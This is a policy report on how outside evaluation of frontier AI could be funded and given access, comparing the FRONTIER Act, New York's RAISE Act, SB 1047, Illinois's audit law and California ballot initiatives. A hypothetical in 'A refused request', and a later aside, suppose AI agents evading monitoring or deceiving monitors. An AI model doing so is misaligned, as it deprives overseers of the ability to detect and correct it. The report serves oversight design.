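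The oversight body would also check the evaluator's physical security and cybersecurity. Trade secrets would be protected by confidentiality agreements and "data vaults", which restrict copying and storage. An evaluator that mishandled trade secrets could lose its designation and face legal action. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection this information needs. Companies would resist giving access if the protection were too weak, but they could use confidentiality to hide findings if it were too strong.

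A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitration authority would make a final, legally binding decision. If the information did not exist, or the developer still did not release it, the evaluator would report what had passed, what had failed and what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

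That rule needs consequences. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who would decide what to do about them. If a developer could release its model after a report of insufficient evidence, it might prefer that result to a documented failure. A law could prevent this by counting missing evidence as a failure whenever the developer had the records and refused to share them.

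Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators of finished products to have access to the developers of the underlying models. They cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data from its automated system. The agency could not give state auditors credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. A company that builds a product on a frontier model might similarly be unable to tell an evaluator how the model was trained.

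Stein and colleagues cite access as a reason to involve public bodies. In their American case studies, regulators of aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity could obtain information on demand, including through random inspections. Regulators of accounting and power grid cybersecurity could generally do so only when they suspected a problem. For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues would start with access closer to that of the first group and narrow it once the risks were clearer and the audits more standardized. Public bodies would also see private auditors' information, so they could check the auditors' work and learn from it.

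Auditors would need security clearances for gray-box and white-box work on highly capable models, and enough expertise to use what they saw. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists made up 70% to 90% of the relevant staff in aviation and medical device regulation, and 40% to 60% in nuclear cybersecurity. If a public AI auditor had 600 staff, the low end of their aviation-based estimate, the aviation proportion would mean 420 to 540 specialists. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence, and an auditor with full legal powers but too few of these specialists would learn little.

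### Access under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has separate access clauses for two kinds of review. A large frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A very large one would also need an assessment, at least every six months, of whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. Both clauses would give the reviewer timely access to materials, records, personnel, systems and other information that is "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, but neither mentions computing credits.

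For the annual audit, the developer could make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies. For the assessments, security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The second standard is better for the evaluator because a very large developer would have to justify a ban on note-taking, which would make it hard to compare thousands of pages of logs.

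The assessment report would also have to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. The bill has no equivalent rule for the annual audit, whose report would have to describe the information the auditor reviewed but would not have to describe what the developer withheld. Extending the disclosure rule to the audit would fix this.

The assessments would cover models the developer uses only internally, which answers part of Apollo's criticism of final-version testing. Evaluators would still have to request information, so they might not learn of a hidden incident. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, usually within 72 hours, but the department would keep those reports confidential. The department could order an extra assessment after an incident.

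### Who decides what becomes public

One of the main disputes over embedded evaluation is about publishing findings. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publication already threaten evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter demands "full editorial control" for evaluators and openness about their methods, findings and access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

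A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. But new models arrive about every two months, so a three-month delay could push a report past the next release. A power to delete findings is more serious than a power to delay them, because readers may never learn what is missing. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, a partial safeguard it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI withheld something important, Apollo could at least tell readers that its access had been limited.

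The FRONTIER Act would limit how long a developer could delay publication and what it could redact. The evaluator would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy, and would have to describe and justify each redaction in the public version. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the responsible Commerce official to review it within another 30 days. The bill doesn't give evaluators or the public this right, and it exempts the reports from freedom of information requests.

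Kalkar and colleagues would publish less. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the findings called for corrective action. Policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous, combined results. The public would get a structured statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. This would protect more confidential information than a redacted report, but give outside researchers less evidence to check the evaluator's reasoning.

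### A refused request

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer's AI agents evade monitoring during internal work. The agents completed 50,000 tasks last month, and the evaluator asks for all the logs, including the reasoning traces. The developer refuses because the logs reveal unreleased research, and instead offers 200 logs chosen by its own staff.

If the agents evaded monitoring in 50 of the tasks, a random sample of 200 logs would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance. The evaluator can't calculate these odds for a sample the developer picked, because the developer's staff could have left out the worst cases, deliberately or not.

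If a developer in a voluntary pilot like OpenAI's refused to share its logs, the evaluator could use the company's dispute procedure. If that failed, an evaluator with publication rights like Apollo's could report the refusal, but the developer would suffer only embarrassment. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund could offer to let the evaluator read the logs in a sandbox on the developer's own computers. That would address the objection about secrecy, but a developer that still refused could leave the fund.

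A public body like the one Stein and colleagues describe could demand the logs and send staff with security clearances to read them. Its power would depend on the law that created it, and their analysis does not cover enforcement. CAISI cannot currently force the developer to comply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused to provide necessary records would be breaking the law. The evaluator could refer the case to the US Attorney General, who could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of refusal. A refusal lasting 180 days could cost the developer $180 million. That would be less than 3.6% of its revenue over the previous three years, because the bill applies this rule only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over that period. The developer could argue in court that 200 logs were enough, and it might have replaced the model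 by the time the court ruled. The evaluator might also hesitate to report a company that had hired it.

An auditor would have a weaker claim to access if the developer owed only the annual audit. The auditor could demand the information needed to check compliance with the developer's own framework. If that framework didn't commit the developer to monitoring internal agents, the developer could argue that the logs were irrelevant.

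Kalkar and colleagues' procedure suits this dispute best. The oversight body would already have judged whether the plan's request for logs was proportionate. The evaluator could show the arbitrator why 200 chosen logs were inadequate, and the arbitrator could order the developer to provide 3,000 randomly selected ones in a data vault. The procedure has no deadline for this decision and no penalty for ignoring it. A levy law could require a ruling within two weeks and apply the FRONTIER Act's daily fines to a developer that disobeyed.

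## Fees on developers in bills and laws

Legislators have drafted several charges on frontier developers, mostly to fund the offices that would handle the developers' paperwork. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 included such a fee, but the version the governor vetoed in September 2024 did not. New York's RAISE Act will charge the largest developers starting January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a narrower fee. A California ballot initiative proposed a much broader charge that could have paid for audits, but the initiative did not reach voters.

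A fee clause may let an office recover the cost of administering a whole law, one section of it, or a single subsection. The office can use the fee to pay an evaluator only if the evaluator's work is part of administering what the clause covers.

| Text | Who would pay | Amount | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 draft | Developers filing certifications, and perhaps others | Enough to cover reasonable costs, and no more | The Frontier Model Division's own duties |
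| SB 1047, as vetoed | Nobody | None | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Pro rata shares of the office's costs | Administering the whole law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years | Enough to offset expenses | The registration scheme |
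| California initiative 25-0034 | AI companies above certain sizes | A registration fee, then up to 0.5% of California revenue a year | All of a new commission's work, including audits |

### How SB 1047 lost its fee

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions before training them. By July it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, with the power to charge fees.

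The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) included a fee when it was introduced, according to the Legislature's digest. The April 16 text told the Division to "levy fees", including one for submitting a certification. The fees had to cover the reasonable costs of administering the section and could not exceed them. Although the bill used the word "levy", these were cost-recovery fees, because the cap left no surplus for anything else.

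The clause set no amount and did not explain how to divide the costs. It also did not specify who would pay. Developers filed the certifications and would have paid that part of the costs, but the bill also regulated operators of large computing clusters, and the clause did not clearly rule out charging them.

The fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund within the state's General Fund. The Division could have spent them only to carry out the same section of the bill, and only after the Legislature appropriated the money. The Legislature could therefore have left some or all of the fees unspent. A testing fund under the same rule would not give evaluators a steady income, which is one of the main attractions of such a fund.

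The section covered the Division's duties. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, lists them: reviewing developers' certifications, advising the attorney general on possible violations, writing safety guidance, publishing anonymized incident reports, and accrediting outside bodies to certify that developers followed the guidance. The list does not include testing models or paying others to test them.

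Some of the Division's work would have come close to testing models. The April text required guidance by July 2026 on the thresholds and benchmarks for deciding which models the bill covered and which qualified for an exemption. The Division could have used fee money to develop those benchmarks, and perhaps to try them on a few models. It might also have hired an expert to examine a model before advising the attorney general. But its list of duties gave it no right to demand a model for testing, so it might have had to rely on publicly available models.

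In summer 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analysis proposed removing the exemption and putting the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models. The July 3 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), made both changes and kept the fee. It also dropped accreditation and required the Division to publish advice on how to conduct an audit. Developers would have hired their own auditors from 2028, so the fees would have funded the advice but not the audits.

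The July text also left unclear what would happen to a developer that did not pay. Its list of unlawful acts, which carried penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training computation for a first violation, did not include failing to pay a fee. Skipping the annual certification would have broken the law, but a developer that filed it and did not pay the fee might not have, unless the Division refused to accept filings without payment.

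In August, Wiener removed the Division. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that some stakeholders "worried about excessive institutional overhead". Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors. The amendments gave the existing Government Operations Agency three of the Division's tasks: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Calvin does not mention the fees, which seem to have disappeared because the bill no longer created the office that would have charged them.

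LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The enrolled version, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August and sent to the governor, contains no fee and no Programs Fund. It would still have required the agency to update its thresholds, auditing rules and guidance every year, with the approval of a board that had grown from five members to nine. Taxpayers would presumably have paid for this work. Any penalties would have gone to an existing fund for the attorney general's enforcement work.

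The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but the veto was not a decision about fees. California's later law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A legislative analysis of SB 53 estimated that it would probably cost the Department of Justice a few million dollars a year, to be paid from the General Fund.

### New York's pro rata assessment

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended by a 2026 bill, creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information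 changes or the model gets a new owner.

The department assesses large developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the operating expenses of administering the law. These include indirect costs, which might mean rent or part of the salaries of the department's lawyers. The clause does not limit the charge to "reasonable" costs, as California does. It also creates no separate fund and does not mention appropriation, so the state's general budget rules would govern how the department receives and spends the money.

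Only large developers pay, but the office also deals with smaller ones. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 72 hours, and members of the public can also send in reports. Large developers will therefore pay for the office to read start-ups' incident reports. This is easier to defend than charging start-ups an equal share, but it departs slightly from the idea that each developer should pay for the oversight it needs. If a competitor's revenue fell below $500 million, the remaining large developers would also have to cover its share.

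After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its statement or correct false information. For unpaid assessments, the law allows "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean the original debt, in which case late payment costs almost nothing extra, or a penalty on top of it, in which case a developer that owed $2 million would pay $4 million. The law's larger fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to faulty documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own safety framework, but not to unpaid assessments. The strongest sanction may be the ban on operating without having paid, although the law doesn't specify how the state would enforce it against a model used over the internet.

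The RAISE Act does not require the office to test models. The office handles incident reports and receives summaries, usually quarterly, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can pass reports to other government bodies, and from 2028 it must publish its own yearly report. It can also make rules, including new requirements for developers to report or publish information.

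The assessment might still pay for a little outside evaluation. If a developer reported that a model had deceived its monitors, the office might need a specialist to judge whether the report made sense, and it could plausibly count the specialist's fee as a cost of reviewing the report. The office could also argue, less convincingly, that paying for a study is part of writing its yearly report, which must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. A developer would probably object that the law provides for reports, not research.

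Such a study could use only the access that any customer has, because the law gives the office no right to a version of a model without safeguards. The New York assessment might therefore fund occasional expert advice, but it is a poor basis for a testing program.

### Dividing a $10 million cost

The RAISE Act charges developers fees "pro rata", or in proportion, but does not specify in proportion to what. The office could choose a measure by rulemaking. Revenue is an obvious candidate, because the office already needs revenue figures to decide which developers are large. It could also use the number of frontier models, since each model adds reports for the office to read.

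Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers share the cost. Together they have $500 billion in annual revenue and 20 frontier models. A fee based on revenue would be $20,000 per billion dollars, and a fee based on the number of models would be $500,000 per model.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Frontier models | Share by revenue | Share by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | 4 | $6,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
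| B | $150 billion | 3 | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| C | $30 billion | 5 | $600,000 | $2,500,000 |
| D | $19 billion | 6 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 |
| E | $1 billion | 2 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $500 billion | 20 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Company E would pay 50 times as much under the second measure as under the first. Company A, which might sell advertising or cloud computing as well as AI, would pay $4 million less. Neither fee would harm the company much, since E's $1 million is 0.1% of its revenue and A's $6 million is 0.002%.

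Counting models would raise the same problem as charging for important updates. The RAISE Act requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version" of a model, and the office would have to decide whether such a version counts as another model. Revenue is harder to manipulate, but the office would have to decide whether to count worldwide sales or only sales in New York.

### The federal registration fee

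Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would create a registration scheme much like New York's. A large developer would have to file similar details with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would have to renew the filing every year, rather than every two years as in New York. The requirement would begin a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large, whichever came later.

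The two schemes would charge slightly different sets of companies. A frontier developer with $400 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI development costs over three years would pay the federal fee but not the New York assessment. A company with higher revenue that had trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years could owe the New York assessment but not the federal fee. The Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds by regulation, which could exempt more companies, but could not lower them.

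The U.S. House bill requires the Commerce Department to charge large developers enough to "offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers only registration, so the fee would pay for collecting the statements, checking them, and publishing a list of the companies that filed. If that took two employees at a total cost of $400,000 a year, and ten developers split the cost equally, each would owe $40,000 a year.

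A developer that failed to pay on time would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. In this example, the total penalty would exceed the fee on the fifth day. This sanction is clearer than New York's. Either the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could sue to collect the penalty.

Most of the expensive work the bill requires is outside its registration subsection. The Commerce Department would have to write rules for developers' safety frameworks, review incident reports and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess the largest developers. Licensing could involve panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks. The registration fee could not pay for any of this work, and the bill does not charge IVOs to apply, so Congress would presumably have to appropriate the money.

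The registration fee also could not fund the part of the bill closest to public testing, the emergency powers, because they are in a different section. These powers would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Before making the formal finding for a longer suspension, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment of the developer's activities, if the Secretary had already published methods for doing so. The assessment could require people with rare skills to run experiments on the model.

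The official in charge of the scheme could also order an extra IVO assessment to reproduce or check earlier findings. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of Kalkar and colleagues' protected reserve for such work, and it does not state who would pay an IVO for a report that Commerce ordered.

The bill could also shrink the New York charge. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Most of the RAISE Act's duties fall into those areas. The bill's preemption clause does not mention fees, and it is unclear whether "new" would exempt a state law already in force. But if New York could no longer enforce those duties, its office would have little to administer and few costs to pass on to developers. Developers would then pay a small federal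 fee, and federal taxpayers would probably pay for the rest of the oversight.

### Two California ballot initiatives

Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, proposed the broadest charge in initiative 25-0034, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, for the November 2026 ballot. The initiative would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with the power to register AI companies, review their plans for preventing harm, and sometimes delay an increase in a system's capabilities.

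According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of ballot measures, the commission would charge companies a registration fee tiered by their revenue from California. After that, companies would pay a yearly assessment of up to 0.5% of that revenue or, in some cases, one based on their spending on AI research and development in the state. Fees, assessments and fines would all go into a California AI Safety Fund, which the commission could use only to carry out the measure.

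The option of basing the fee on research spending would cover well-funded laboratories that have little to sell. The initiative's size thresholds included a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A laboratory could meet all of these without any revenue.

The initiative also allowed for startup costs, since a new office needs staff before it can send its first invoices. If the registration fees were too small to set up the commission, the state could advance it up to $10 million, which the commission would have to repay with interest within three years of the first yearly assessments. A levy for testing would need similar startup funding, or evaluators would have to wait for the first payments before they could begin work.

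The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A fee at the 0.5% ceiling could have raised much more. If the regulated companies together had $40 billion in revenue from California, a rate of 0.125% would cover a $50 million budget, and the full 0.5% would raise $200 million.

Unlike the fees in SB 1047 and the two registration schemes, this money could have paid for outside scrutiny of developers. The commission's duties included investigations and audits, and its estimated costs included hiring AI specialists. The commission would also have had a reason to order tests, because it would have needed to know what a more capable system could do before deciding whether to delay it. It would have certified independent evaluators, but the analysis does not specify whether the commission or the companies would pay them. If the companies did,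 the fund would not have solved the repeat-business problem.

The commission could have fined a company up to 20% of its California revenue for certain violations, and the money would have gone into the commission's own fund. A company with $5 billion in California revenue could have faced a $1 billion fine, enough to cover a $50 million annual budget for 20 years. This is a weakness because it would have given the commission a financial reason to find violations. A testing fund could avoid this by sending fines elsewhere, as the final version of SB 1047 did.

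A companion initiative, 25-0033, proposed a separate commission to make sure that certain AI companies served the public. The commission could have carried out audits and investigations. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, those companies would have paid a yearly assessment of 1% to 2% of their gross revenue in California. On $40 billion of such revenue, that would be $400 million to $800 million a year, more than anyone has proposed for a testing fund.

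Neither measure reached the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* and *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. For 25-0034, the California Secretary of State required 546,651 valid signatures within 180 days. That is a high bar for any campaign, so the failure is weak evidence about whether voters would support charging AI companies.

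### Turning a fee into a levy

New York could turn its assessment into something close to a levy with a short amendment, without creating a new tax or setting a rate. If the legislature required the office to commission independent evaluations, their cost would become an expense of administering the law, which the existing clause allows the department to pass on to developers. The legislature would also need to add a right of access to unreleased models and records.

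The result would resemble the regulator-run pool in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, but it would not protect the funding as a true levy would. The department could cut its testing budget one year and charge developers less, unless the law also set a minimum or created a separate fund.

The FRONTIER Act would need more changes. Replacing "this subsection" with "this Act" in the fee clause would let Commerce charge developers for licensing IVOs, reading incident reports and preparing technical assessments. But the largest developers would still hire their own IVOs. To change that, Congress would have to require Commerce or another body to hire the IVOs and add their fees to the costs that developers share.

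A testing duty would also make the formula for dividing the costs much more important. If New York's office spent $100 million on evaluations in addition to its $10 million running costs, company E in the earlier example would owe $220,000 under the revenue measure or $11 million under the model count. The larger sum is 1.1% of its revenue, enough to influence how many models it released. Company D would owe about $4.2 million or $33 million. Because the choice of formula would change the fees so much, the legislature should write it into the law instead of leaving the office to choose it under pressure from the companies that would pay.

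## Laws and bills on outside review that create no pooled fund

Legislators have mostly left developers in control of the money for outside review. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, and the FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of review. California and Connecticut approve or register reviewers but let companies decide whether to use them.

Two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to be audited.

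| Text | Must the developer get a review? | Who hires and pays the reviewer? | Who approves the reviewer? | Fee on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Yes, every year | The developer | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Yes, at least every six months | The developer hires; no rule on pay | Commerce Department | None |
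| California SB 813 | No | The company under review may pay | Government Operations Agency | None |
| California AB 1405 | No | Left to the parties | Government Operations Agency, through a registry | Annual, amount not set in the law |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Not in the official summary | Department of Consumer Protection | Not in the official summary |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an outside auditor annually, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time, which might be less than the cost of a thorough audit, and up to $3 million after that.

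The audit clause in Illinois's AI safety law covers only "this Section", which deals with safety frameworks, reports on new models and summaries of risks from internal use. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections are in other sections. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on the developer's obligations under the whole Act. The auditor would check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its framework, but would not have to judge the quality of those tests.

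Illinois does not license auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Few such standards exist for frontier AI, so the developer will have a lot of freedom to decide who is competent and what a proper audit involves.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets the redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and other protected material. This makes it harder for the state to tell whether an audit found no problems because there were none or because the auditor was lenient.

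Illinois also charges large developers a fee, much like New York's. From 2027, each must pay a pro rata share of what the state's emergency management agency expects to spend on administering the Act, plus any costs from earlier years that the fees did not cover. The fee does not pay for audits, because each developer hires its own auditor.

### Two reviews under the FRONTIER Act

The annual audit requirement in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is worded almost the same as the one in the Illinois law, and the developer again hires and pays the auditor. The federal penalty is much larger, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

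In the second review, for very large developers, an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department would have to decide whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so the IVO would also have to assess those benefits.

After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. The developer would have to include that opinion in its own report to the department, due 30 days after the original assessment. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

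The bill sets stricter payment rules for audits than for reviews by IVOs, although the audits are less demanding. An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains neither rule. It requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which presumably means paying it, and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the department would have to write within 180 days. Congress could close this gap by applying both bans to IVOs.

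A very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the department first licensed one with the capacity to take on work. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect. If the department had licensed only one IVO by the end of that year, every very large developer might have to hire it.

### Approved reviewers without a duty to use them

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. OpenAI is a member of the association.

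SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. The first designations could come later. The final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It also states that no company has to hire an IVO to develop or operate AI in California.

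A company might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. In a letter opposing the bill, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that this provision could push companies to get audits defensively. It also called the scheme premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed outside review.

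The alliance's criticism of the qualifications is stronger. SB 813 directs the agency to consider an applicant's expertise and independence, but sets no minimum experience and does not require independent validation of the applicant's methods. The state could give the same designation to a strong evaluator and a weak one. The agency could fix this in its rules, but developers will help shape them because its advisory working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

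AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would probably fall outside this definition unless it was part of a compliance check.

AB 1405 is the only law in the table known to charge reviewers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors will pay annual registration fees into a fund, which the state can use to administer the law once the Legislature appropriates the money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis reported that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $100,000. A large accounting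 firm could easily afford that, but the fee could keep a small nonprofit out of the market.

Connecticut's pilot is smaller. It allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five organizations and requires a separate evaluation of the program (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, describes the scheme as voluntary. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia authorized a study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful, and that an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

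### Safeguards in place of a pool

Under these laws and bills, the developer chooses and pays its reviewers, with safeguards meant to protect their independence. Each safeguard addresses a different conflict of interest.

| Safeguard | Found in | Conflict it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Illinois law, FRONTIER audit | An auditor that owns shares in the developer | The hope of future contracts |
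| Ban on pay tied to results | Illinois law, FRONTIER audit, SB 813 | A bonus for a favorable report | Repeat business for lenient reviewers |
| Licensing or designation | FRONTIER assessment, SB 813 | Reviewers who lack skill or independence | The developer's choice among approved reviewers |
| Funding disclosure | FRONTIER assessment, SB 813 | Hidden dependence on the industry | Dependence that everyone can see |
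| Limits on job-seeking | AB 1405 | An auditor negotiating for a job during the audit | A job offer soon afterwards |
| Yearly federal report on IVOs | FRONTIER Act | Dependence across the whole market | Any problem that Congress does not act on |

Neither the Illinois measure nor the FRONTIER Act defines "financial interest". If the term means only owning shares, an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. If it covers any financial benefit, no paid auditor could qualify. Regulators or courts will have to settle on a definition between these two. Accenture's dealings with Anthropic would be a useful test case for it.

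AB 1405 comes closer to addressing such business ties. It bars auditors from taking on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably impair their independence. An earlier version barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit.

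The strongest protection against leniency is the threat of losing a license under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it could also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every possible fault, making the serious ones harder to find.

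The threat also depends on somebody discovering the failure. If a lenient IVO approved weak safeguards and nothing went wrong for three years, it could keep its license and collect fees throughout. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by the models they assess. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity may be necessary, since few organizations would risk a billion-dollar claim for a much smaller fee, but the immunity makes the license the main check on an IVO's work.

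The department would have to find that an applicant was independent of the AI industry before issuing a license. It would also set rules requiring IVOs to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their staff and leaders. These rules would reveal whether an IVO depended on one developer's grants. They would do less about fees from developers, which the bill treats as the normal way to fund the work.

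The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, identify barriers to entry and judge how independent the IVOs were. This could reveal a pattern that no single disclosure would show, such as developers repeatedly moving to the IVO with the mildest reports. The first report would be due a year after enactment, but if the department licensed the first IVO nine months after enactment, developers would not have to hire one until month 21. That report could describe the supply of reviewers, but might have no assessments to examine.

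### The case for letting developers hire

Letting developers hire reviewers is quicker than building a fund. The FRONTIER Act's audits would start a year after the bill became law, and nobody would first have to set a levy, collect it or appoint a fund administrator. The Illinois audit clause takes longer to start but needs no new institution. Since new models appear every few months, a modest review in 2028 could prevent more harm than a better one in 2031.

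In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would supervise the private bodies and could withdraw their licenses, but would not need to write every technical rule itself.

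Ball's plan offers developers a much larger reward than SB 813, under which an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. His plan would give certified developers real legal protection, which should persuade more of them to join. But a bad certificate would also do more harm, because people hurt by the misuse of a poorly checked model might be unable to sue its developer.

Competition among reviewers is valuable while nobody knows the best way to test frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them current. One might specialize in reading models' reasoning and another in attacking their safeguards, and each could hire subcontractors for work outside its expertise. The selection committee of a single fund might favor the methods its members already know.

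Relying on developer-hired audits would also save a state some administrative work, because it would not have to award contracts or set prices. But the Commerce Department would still have to license IVOs, consult expert panels and read their reports. Even California's registry, which assigns no work to anyone, could cost several million dollars a year.

### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

Critics reply that a developer can choose the reviewer least likely to find problems. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a mandate without well-designed institutions could let the industry capture oversight.

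The developer could do this even with an honest reviewer. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 5% of attempts. An IVO that tries the task 100 times has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one success, while one that tries it ten times has about a 40% chance. The Commerce Department might reject the second IVO's plan if this were the only test, but a plan could cover hundreds of tests, and officials would find it hard to compare every such choice. The developer could then hire the second IVO and accurately describe it as licensed and independent.

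The small number of customers makes the problem worse. An IVO whose only clients were five frontier developers, with equal work for each, would get 20% of its income from each one, or half if it had only two. Losing one client might force such an IVO to dismiss staff, while an accounting firm with hundreds of clients can absorb the loss.

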